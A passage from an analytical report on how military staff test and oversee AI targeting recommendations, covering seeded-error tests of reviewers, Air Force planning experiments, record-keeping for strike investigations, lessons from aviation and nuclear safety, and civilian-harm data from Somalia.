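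This separation means reviewers know they are in an exercise. They probably take more care as a result, so they are likely to miss more errors in real work than in the test. Trainers can reduce this difference by using the normal screens, time limits and interruptions, and by running some sessions late in a shift.

Exercises can also prepare people for their next shift. Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2007 that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and feedback made people less likely to miss rare targets afterwards. Reviewers could spend ten minutes on training cases, half of them containing errors, before opening the live queue. Nobody appears to have tested this in targeting.

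### A test with 100 wrong recommendations

The staff first choose the kinds of error they want to catch. They should take most examples from the tool's real mistakes, since invented ones are often too easy. They should also replace the examples regularly so that reviewers do not learn to recognise them. The table shows a possible test with invented results.

| What is wrong | Example | Errors seeded | Errors missed |
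|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | A lorry carrying pipes, labelled as a launcher | 25 | 3 |
| Status | A former barracks that is now a clinic | 25 | 8 |
| Location | The right building, with its neighbour's coordinates | 25 | 1 |
| Friendly forces | A partner's patrol, labelled as hostile | 25 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 12 |

The test needs to mix these 100 cases with correct recommendations. If one case in ten is wrong, the test has 1,000 cases, which take 250 hours at 15 minutes each. Twenty reviewers could finish in about three months at an hour a week each. If one case in a hundred is wrong, the test would be more like working with an accurate tool, but it would take 2,500 hours. The shorter test is more practical, but it will probably make the reviewers look better than they are, since people miss fewer errors when errors are common.

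The reviewers missed 12 of the 100 errors, so the true miss rate could plausibly lie between about 6 and 20 percent. Outdated status is clearly the main weakness. Reviewers missed eight of the 25 errors of that type, though a sample that small gives only a rough estimate (the true rate could be about 15 to 54 percent). The staff should stop using the tool's recommendations for buildings in towns until they have changed the screen or the evidence rules and repeated the test.

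Suppose the reviewers had caught all 100 errors. If their true miss rate is m, their chance of catching every one is (1 − m)^100. At a miss rate of 3 percent, the chance is just under 5 percent. A perfect score therefore rules out miss rates much above 3 percent with 95 percent confidence, but it does not show that the rate is zero. If the tool makes 1,000 recommendations a day and 50 are wrong, reviewers with a 3 percent miss rate would miss an average of three wrong ones every two days.

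When reviewers catch every seeded error, dividing 3 by the number of errors gives an approximate upper limit on their miss rate. For the 25 cases with friendly forces, where nobody missed anything, this gives 12 percent; the exact limit is 11 percent. To lower the limit to 1 percent, reviewers would have to catch 299 errors without a miss. Even then, the result would apply only to errors like those in the test, and only if the cases were varied and the work was spread across the reviewers.

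The staff also need to count how many of the 900 correct recommendations the reviewers refused, because someone who refuses everything will catch all 100 errors. The test should also include correct warnings about civilians and cases in which the tool failed to give a necessary warning.

A second group of similar reviewers can judge the same cases without the tool. If they misidentify only two of the 100 objects, the tool's advice is probably causing most of the first group's 12 misses, and a better screen may help. If they also get about 12 wrong, the images or records are too poor for anyone to do much better. The commander should set the pass mark for each type of error before seeing any results, or the staff may decide afterwards that 12 misses are acceptable.

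### The US Air Force's planning experiments

Since 2025, the US Air Force has compared people working with and without AI in a series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Executive Gov reports that in the first sprint, crews worked through a combat scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with new software. That order makes it hard to separate the benefit of the software from the benefit of practice.

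The second experiment, in summer 2025, dealt with choosing a weapon for an already identified target. In *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude told The War Zone that the software offered ten options in about eight seconds, while the human crews took 16 minutes to offer three. Some of the options would not have worked.

The U.S. Department of War's official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, reports that the software was about as accurate as people. It adds that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. A commander who spent ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes to look through those for one problem, so in practice the software would also have to choose which ones the commander sees.

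In the third experiment, held that autumn, crews and software drew up whole courses of action. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable, compared with 48 percent of the human plans, which took about 19 minutes. These figures compare the best of several tools with people in general. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that the organisers had also deliberately given the crews unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up and reformatted all its briefing data beforehand. None of the tools was ready for operational use.

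The Air Force then combined several companies' tools in May 2026. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports that early results again showed faster decisions, though the analysis was still under way in July. In a later experiment, a Space Force officer led a joint crew and researchers collected data on workload (Edwards, 2026, *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*).

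These experiments are good evidence that software can speed up planning, and some evidence that it can improve plans for unfamiliar problems. The public accounts do not cover how often crews accepted a bad plan from the software, or whether anyone tested the crews with false targets. Henley reports that the crews' trust in the tools grew during the third experiment, but that is good news only if they could still recognise a bad plan. The Air Force could test this with little extra effort by adding 100 plans with known faults to the next experiment, such as one that uses an infrared-guided weapon on a cloudy day, and counting how many the crews approve.

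### Keeping the skill to work without the tool

Reviewers can catch a tool's mistakes only if they can do some of its work themselves, and they may lose that ability if they never practise it. In a 2025 study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after doctors there began using AI to find growths. The doctors found a precancerous growth in 28 percent of patients before the change and 22 percent afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the fall.

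According to *When AI Leads to Skill Decay*, from Dartmouth's Tuck School, the danger may be greatest with a tool that is inconsistent but usually right. People then practise too little to handle its failures, and new staff may never learn the skill. Kevin Crowston, who studies software developers, told Scientific American that people who use AI can perform well because they are "basically borrowing skills from the AI".

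New analysts should therefore learn to identify vehicles and buildings from raw images, and pass a test on it, before they see the tool's labels. After that, they could work without the tool for half a day a month, about 2.5 percent of a 160-hour working month. Stein points out that an organisation can do this only if it keeps the underlying data, the older analysis software and the manual procedures. A cell that keeps them can also go on working when an enemy jams its network.

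In 2008, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with an automated aid. Those who saw the aid fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than those who had only been told it could fail, though they still did not check everything. Trainers should let analysts approve a false target in an exercise and then show them the image they did not open.

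Asking people what they would do is a poor substitute for testing them. Stein describes cockpit experiments in which pilots said they would not shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, then did so in the simulator. Analysts who say they would question the tool should still have to demonstrate it. Those who fail the monthly session held without the tool should not review its recommendations until they pass.

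## Learning from errors, and the limits of the comparison with aviation and nuclear power

Training exercises contain only the errors that trainers have thought of. Real operations produce others, and a staff can learn from them only if somebody notices them, reports them and traces their causes. Many are near misses, errors that could have led to an accidental engagement but were caught in time or did no harm by luck. An analyst who realises at the last minute that a "launcher" is a crane lorry has found the same fault that investigators might otherwise find after a strike.

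Aviation and nuclear power became much safer partly by studying their own errors. Armed forces can copy many of these industries' methods but lack some of the conditions that make those methods work.

### Recording enough to trace an error

If a strike hits a clinic that the software had listed as a command post, the cause might be an outdated database entry, a model update, a low threshold, a misleading summary or a hurried review. Investigators can tell these apart only if the software saved the relevant records at the time.

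| What to record | What investigators can find out |
|---|---|
| Every image and database entry behind the recommendation, with its version and date | Whether the evidence was wrong or out of date that day |
| The model's version and settings, including the threshold | Whether other targets may have the same error |
| The question and documents that staff gave a language model, and its full answer | Whether the model left something out or made something up |
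| The reviewer's log: screens shown, files opened, time spent, and first and later answers | Whether the reviewer had a real chance to notice, and whether the tool or a colleague talked them out of a correct judgement |
| Objections, warnings and waivers, and who dealt with them | Whether somebody had already found the problem |
| The result of the strike, and later reports from any source | Whether the approval was right |

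With these records, investigators can rerun the old software on the old data, changing one thing at a time. If the "command post" label disappears when they substitute a newer image, the evidence was out of date. If it disappears when they go back to last month's model, the update probably caused the error. Investigators cannot run these tests if the system overwrites old models and database entries.

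Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for traceable systems and for states to develop common practices for auditing them and reviewing their use afterward. It warns that an unreliable machine inference may be invisible to the user and in later reports. A strike report that reads "command post, confirmed by two analysts" would not show that both analysts had relied on the same label.

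The records should also cover refused recommendations and cancelled strikes, because these include the near misses. Staff can also use the records to calculate error rates for each version of a model. Suppose 600 strikes used the old version and six hit the wrong target, while 400 used the new version and 24 hit the wrong target. The update coincided with a rise in the error rate from 1 to 6 percent. Without version numbers, staff would see only the 3 percent average across all 1,000 strikes.

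The outcome field needs an "unknown" option, or staff will record every strike that nobody complained about as a success. A copy of the whole record should go to an office outside the strike commander's control, so that nobody can alter it afterwards.

### How aviation learns from mistakes

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its way to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the TWA crew.

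The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over them, began running what became the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send in accounts of errors and hazards. NASA's analysts may phone for details. They then remove the names, add the account to a public database and alert whoever can fix the problem.

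The FAA may not use safety reports sent to NASA to punish anyone, except where they concern accidents or crimes. If it learns of a violation in another way, it generally waives the penalty if the pilot reported the violation to NASA within ten days and did not break the rule deliberately. NASA has received well over a million reports, which have led to changes in charts, airport markings and procedures. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports does not show how common a problem is.

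Protection from punishment seems to make people much more willing to report errors. In 2001 Denmark passed a law that shielded air traffic controllers who reported their own errors. According to Peter Majgaard Nørbjerg (2003), the Danish air traffic service received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. Most of the increase probably came from controllers reporting errors they would previously have kept to themselves. People also have more reason to report when the form is short and they can see that earlier reports led to action.

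The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents. Congress made it fully independent of the Department of Transportation in the mid-1970s so that it could criticise the regulator. The board looks for the probable cause and recommends changes, but cannot order them. The FAA has to answer its recommendations within 90 days, and litigants may not use the board's reports as evidence in suits for damages. After the loss of Flight 514, the FAA required large airliners to carry equipment that warns pilots when they are getting too close to the ground, and crashes like it became much rarer.

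### Peer reviews after Three Mile Island

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979 had a similar history. A relief valve stuck open, the operators misread their instruments and cut the flow of emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and its operators had also reduced the cooling water. The reactor was at low power, and they realised their mistake in time. Engineers at the manufacturer understood the danger, but the operators in Pennsylvania never received a clear warning.

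By the end of 1979, American power companies had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Roughly every two years, it sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other plants. The team spends about two weeks watching people work, compares what it sees with the best practice elsewhere, and grades the plant. INPO does not publish the grades, but it shares them with the heads of the other companies, and the industry's insurer takes them into account.

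Companies accept this from their competitors because an accident at one plant could close all of them. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by 1990. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules in those years, so INPO was responsible for only part of the decline.

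Peer reviewers can also miss problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant discovered that leaking acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid. The corrosion had gone on for years, and neither federal inspectors nor the industry's reviewers had caught it.

A targeting staff could copy the visits fairly easily. A team from another headquarters could follow 20 targets from nomination to assessment, watch reviewers on a busy night and report privately. Secrecy would not prevent this, because the team would have security clearance to see everything.

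### How armed forces investigate themselves

The US military already uses much of aviation's approach to investigate crashes of its own aircraft. A safety board promises witnesses confidentiality and looks for causes, while a separate inquiry gathers evidence for the public and the courts. An inquiry into a strike that kills civilians is usually internal and ordered by a commander, and witnesses know that it may lead to discipline.

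Such inquiries tend to focus on whether anybody broke a rule. A Pentagon investigation of a 2018 drone strike in Somalia accepted that a woman and child had died but found that the staff had followed standard procedures (Pulitzer Center, 2023). A safety investigator would treat that finding as a reason to examine the procedures.

An analyst who almost approved a wrong target has little reason to tell the officer who writes their appraisal. A confidential reporting system for near misses would help, but it can't promise protection in every case, because states have a duty to investigate suspected war crimes and the families of the dead have a claim to know who was responsible. The best compromise is probably to hold two separate inquiries, as after an aircraft accident, one to learn what went wrong and the other to determine who was responsible. Protection should cover honest mistakes but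 not recklessness or intent.

Secrecy keeps lessons from spreading even when an inquiry finds them. The Pentagon has released neither its findings on the Minab strike nor the results of its second review of the 2019 attack on a vehicle in Barisha, Syria, which Shabibi describes. DeCamp (2026), in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*, reports that US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025.

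Outsiders therefore find many of the errors. The Pentagon gives Congress a yearly report on civilian casualties, which few other armed forces do. For 2025 it accepted that American strikes in Yemen had killed 153 civilians in three incidents, including 80 at a port and 68 at a detention centre. Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian harm, had referred all three incidents to the military, according to its *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). Airwars counts at least 224 deaths in at least 30 incidents during the seven-week campaign.

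### The American civilian-harm plan

The most ambitious attempt to build a learning system for strikes was the Pentagon's Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan of August 2022. Just Security traces it to damning press reports about strikes in Afghanistan and Syria. The plan had 11 objectives and 133 actions, which the Pentagon was supposed to finish by the end of September 2025. It called for specialist staff in the regional commands, a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, a shared database of incidents, red teams to challenge identifications, and standard terms for degrees of certainty.

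A May evaluation by the DoD Inspector General (2026) found that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed four. The database was on schedule to open in October 2025. But commands struggled to hire qualified people, and the steering committee did not settle which offices were responsible for which actions until December 2024. Offices entered their own results into the software used to track progress, and an official admitted that the data were incomplete and inaccurate.

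In February 2025 the acting policy chief and the Army secretary proposed eliminating or greatly reducing the centre. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but the Army stopped paying for the database and for red-team instructors, and the steering committee stopped meeting. According to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026), the centre shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025, and officials excluded the remaining staff from inquiries into major incidents such as Minab.

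Commanders had objected to cutting the civilian-protection program. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reports that Central Command warned of an "increased risk of target misidentification". The command had 16 civilian-protection specialists (10, by The Intercept's account) before the cuts and one when the war with Iran began. Across the department, the number fell from a little under 200 to about two dozen.

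Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett (2026), in *From Promise to Peril*, argue that the cuts have contributed to more civilian casualties. That seems likely, since the people cut were responsible for asking who used a building. But nobody has shown that a full team would have examined the school in Minab, and commanders who bypassed warnings about old data might have bypassed the team too.

The programme's future was undecided as of the last public report. In April 2026 the Pentagon's policy chief proposed restoring it with 70 full-time staff and moving the centre from the Army to the Joint Staff. *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (Fadel and Bowman, 2026) reports that Hegseth had not signed the proposal by 31 August. *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026) reports that the United States sent nobody in September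 when an international group on civilian protection that it had helped to found met at NATO headquarters.

Restoring the staff would not by itself restore the database. The inspector general noted that the centre needed the database for three of the nine duties Congress had given it. Without a common record, each command can repeat another's mistake, as the TWA crew did.

### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

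Only one public analysis compares civilian harm before and after a force introduced an AI targeting tool. In November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept published Shabibi's study of Somalia, where US forces began using Maven's computer vision in December 2017. It counts alleged US strikes, and the minimum number of civilians reported killed, in the two years before and the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures.

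| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So of the 54 additional deaths, about 35 came from the additional strikes and 19 from the higher rate. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from roughly nine of 64 to 32 of 153, but this is weak evidence of a real change because a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in five.

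American policy changed at about the same time. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which lifted a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill civilians. The White House would neither confirm nor deny this (The Intercept, 2020). His administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike, even if software played no part.

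The last nine months of the "before" period already fell under the looser rules, so comparing them with the following nine months would remove much of the effect of the policy change. Nobody seems to have published this partial test, and with so few strikes the result would be uncertain.

The Pentagon has also not disclosed which strikes used Maven. According to New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes*, Airwars' count for 2023 may attribute other forces' strikes to the United States, and counts for earlier years could have the same problem. The deaths also include any that commanders foresaw and accepted, which do not result from accidental engagements.

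Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm, but does not claim to prove that it caused the deaths. This is a fair reading, because the figures are hard to reconcile with a large safety benefit but are consistent with either a modest benefit or a modest harm.

### The case that AI can reduce civilian harm

The best-known argument on the other side comes from Larry Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski, whose 2022 report *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* began with how past strikes had killed civilians. They proposed software to address particular failures, which could alert a crew when civilians enter the area, compare the latest image with the one used for the harm estimate, warn that operators may have lost track of one vehicle and started following another, or recognise a red cross on a roof.

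Several of these warnings address common human errors, but the report is a set of proposals with no results from real operations. Its tools also differ from software that nominates targets, even where one company sells both. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes Palantir's new emphasis on civilian protection, and a Palantir spokesperson told The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war.

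There are early signs that warning tools could be practical. The Intercept reports that the civilian protection centre built an AI assistant for analysing the civilian environment, and that it cut assessment time by 97 percent in an Army exercise. That could let staff do assessments they now skip, provided the faster assessments find the same schools as the slower ones, which the exercise figure does not measure.

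To find out whether a warning tool reduces mistaken strikes, researchers would have to compare similar targets under the same rules, with and without the tool, and have people outside the strike staff establish what each target was. A force could introduce the tool at different headquarters on randomly chosen dates, while every headquarters kept its existing safeguards. If 5 percent of strikes are wrong without the tool and 2.5 percent with it, researchers would need about 900 strikes in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, which could take years in a small campaign. Testing staff on old cases where the target's true identity is known would be quicker and put nobody at risk.

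The comparison should include the total number of wrong strikes as well as the error rate. If a tool halves the error rate but its users carry out three times as many strikes, the number of wrong strikes rises by 50 percent, so Palantir and Shabibi could both be right.

### How practice drifts away from procedure

On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The weather was clear, the helicopters were on a routine flight, and the crew of an Air Force radar plane was there to track air traffic. Scott Snook, an Army officer and organisational researcher, explained in *Friendly Fire* (2000) how so many safeguards failed together.

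A written order barred allied aircraft from the no-fly zone until fighters had searched it. Army helicopters regularly went in earlier, which had never caused trouble. Inside the zone, their crews also stayed on the radio frequency and IFF code meant for flights outside it. The radar crew had come to treat helicopters as largely somebody else's responsibility. The fighter pilots knew little of this and believed they were the first to enter, so they assumed any helicopter they met was probably hostile.

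Neither fighter received a lasting friendly IFF reply. The lead pilot made a fast pass, mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi Hind helicopters, and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman answered "Tally two", meaning he could see two helicopters, but the lead pilot took this as confirmation that they were Hinds. The fighters had shot down both helicopters about eight minutes after the first radar contact.

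Snook called this process practical drift. People adapt a rule to their own work. If the adaptation saves time and nothing bad happens, it becomes normal. Each group still assumes the others follow the written version. The mismatch stays harmless until the groups have to rely on one another in a hurry.

The military's response also shows why people keep quiet about mistakes. A court martial tried one officer from the radar aircraft and acquitted him. Blaming him would not have revealed that helicopter crews had long been using the wrong code, and a crew might have expected trouble for admitting this earlier.

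A targeting cell can drift in the same way. Reviewers might start opening only the newer image because the older one is slow to load, while the commander still assumes they compare the two. The software's records would show this within days. Supervisors should ask why before they reprimand anyone, because the cause may be a bad procedure or a slow server. If they decide the shortcut is acceptable, they should change the written rule and tell everyone who relies on it.

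### Whether serious accidents are inevitable

Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied Three Mile Island, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will produce disasters however hard people try to prevent them. These systems combine interactive complexity, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways nobody foresees, with tight coupling, meaning that one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. He recommended radically redesigning or abandoning the most dangerous systems that had both.

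In the 1980s Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts studied organisations that seemed to contradict him, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and called them high-reliability organisations. In *Robust human organizations* (AIhub, 2019), the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich describes five practices that later researchers found in them. Staff treat a lack of reported near misses as a sign that they are not looking hard enough. They also invite competing interpretations of an event, keep a small group watching the whole operation, practise responding to surprises, and let anyone halt the work.

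Dietterich concludes that nobody should use AI where the surrounding organisation cannot become this reliable. His example is face recognition. At 15 public events, police in South Wales used it to catch 234 wanted people but had 2,451 false alarms. Staff in a control room can check every alarm, but an officer facing someone who may be armed cannot. Similarly, the same targeting tool could be acceptable in a headquarters with two days to study a warehouse but unacceptable for a crew with 20 seconds.

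Scott Sagan tested both theories against the safety record of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a long list of close calls, though he had expected the record to support the optimists. During the Cuban missile crisis, operators at a radar in New Jersey reported a missile on its way from Cuba to Florida. A training tape of an attack was running when a satellite came into view, and the operators confused the two.

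Sagan's doubts about redundancy matter most here, because a second check is the usual remedy for a wrong strike. A backup adds parts that can fail in new ways, as the training tape did. People also relax when they know someone else is checking, and managers may use the extra safety to go faster. A commander who doubles the number of strikes because two people now review each one loses the safety that the second review added.

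The disagreement between the two sides is hard to settle from the historical record. Decades without a disaster may reflect reliability or luck, and a disaster can always be blamed on a lapse in good practice. Dietterich, drawing on Paul Scharre's *Army of None*, writes that the Navy overhauled Aegis training after the Vincennes shootdown and adopted many high-reliability practices. Even so, the Gettysburg, another Aegis cruiser, fired on two friendly jets in 2024.

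The disagreement matters less for targeting than it might seem, because both camps have reason to favour a pause before a strike where one is possible. Perrow's account fits the Patriot battery that fired because its automatic mode combined with an order to make the launchers ready. It fits Minab less well, because the main failure there was an old record that nobody corrected, which ordinary diligence could have fixed. Unlike a reactor operator, a commander can often choose how tightly the steps are connected. A strike on a fixed building can wait a day, unless someone has linked the database, the recommendation and the order to fire so closely that no one has time to intervene.

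### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike the terrain that pilots must avoid, an enemy studies how a force identifies targets and adapts, so a tool's past error rate may be a poor guide to next month's. Publishing lessons as freely as NASA does could also show an enemy which decoys work. That is a reason to keep some technical details secret, but not to withhold the number of civilians killed or the finding that a database was ten years old. Allies and other headquarters with clearances can receive the full findings.

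Wrong strikes are also harder to detect and investigate than airliner crashes. When an airliner crashes, everyone knows that something went wrong, and investigators have the wreckage and the flight recorders. A building hit by mistake may be rubble in enemy territory that investigators cannot reach. Admiral Cooper told Congress in May 2026 that of a few dozen allegations of civilian casualties in Iran, only the one at Minab matched an American strike. The Intercept reports that he also said the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. Airwars has recorded hundreds of incidents in the war, though American forces may not have caused most of them.

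A force that waits for complaints will miss wrong strikes that left no witnesses or killed nobody. It could instead choose strikes at random and investigate them as if someone had complained. If 2 percent of strikes were wrong, a sample of 500 would contain about ten wrong ones, enough to show a pattern. Investigators would fail to establish the facts in some cases and should publish the number of such cases.

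The incentives also differ. A pilot who makes a fatal mistake usually dies with the passengers, and an airline gains nothing from a crash. A targeting staff's job is to destroy things, and the people who suffer from its worst errors are mostly strangers abroad. Commanders do have selfish reasons to avoid errors, since a wrong strike wastes a missile and can help an enemy recruit. Central Command told Hegseth's staff that the civilian-harm programme had improved its precision, "making us more lethal". The risk of friendly fire gives commanders an even stronger reason. But they face pressure for more targets every day, and the consequences of a wrong strike may not appear for months, if they appear at all.

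The military conducts its own inquiries, but no outside regulator can make it stop using a targeting tool. Nuclear operators take INPO's private reviews seriously partly because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut down a plant, and in aviation the FAA can ground an aircraft. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article, criticizes the lack of any rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. The inspector general recommended a plan to make the Pentagon comply with the law on civilian casualties, but the under secretary for policy disagreed that one was needed, and the recommendation remained unresolved.

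Congress could give an inspector with the necessary clearances the right to see the raw records and to suspend a tool's use on a given type of target until it passes a new test. Commanders would object, with some reason, to an outsider who could switch off software in the middle of a war. Limiting the power to fixed sites, and exempting missile defence and troops under fire, would answer most of that objection, because staff could still prepare strikes on fixed sites without the tool.
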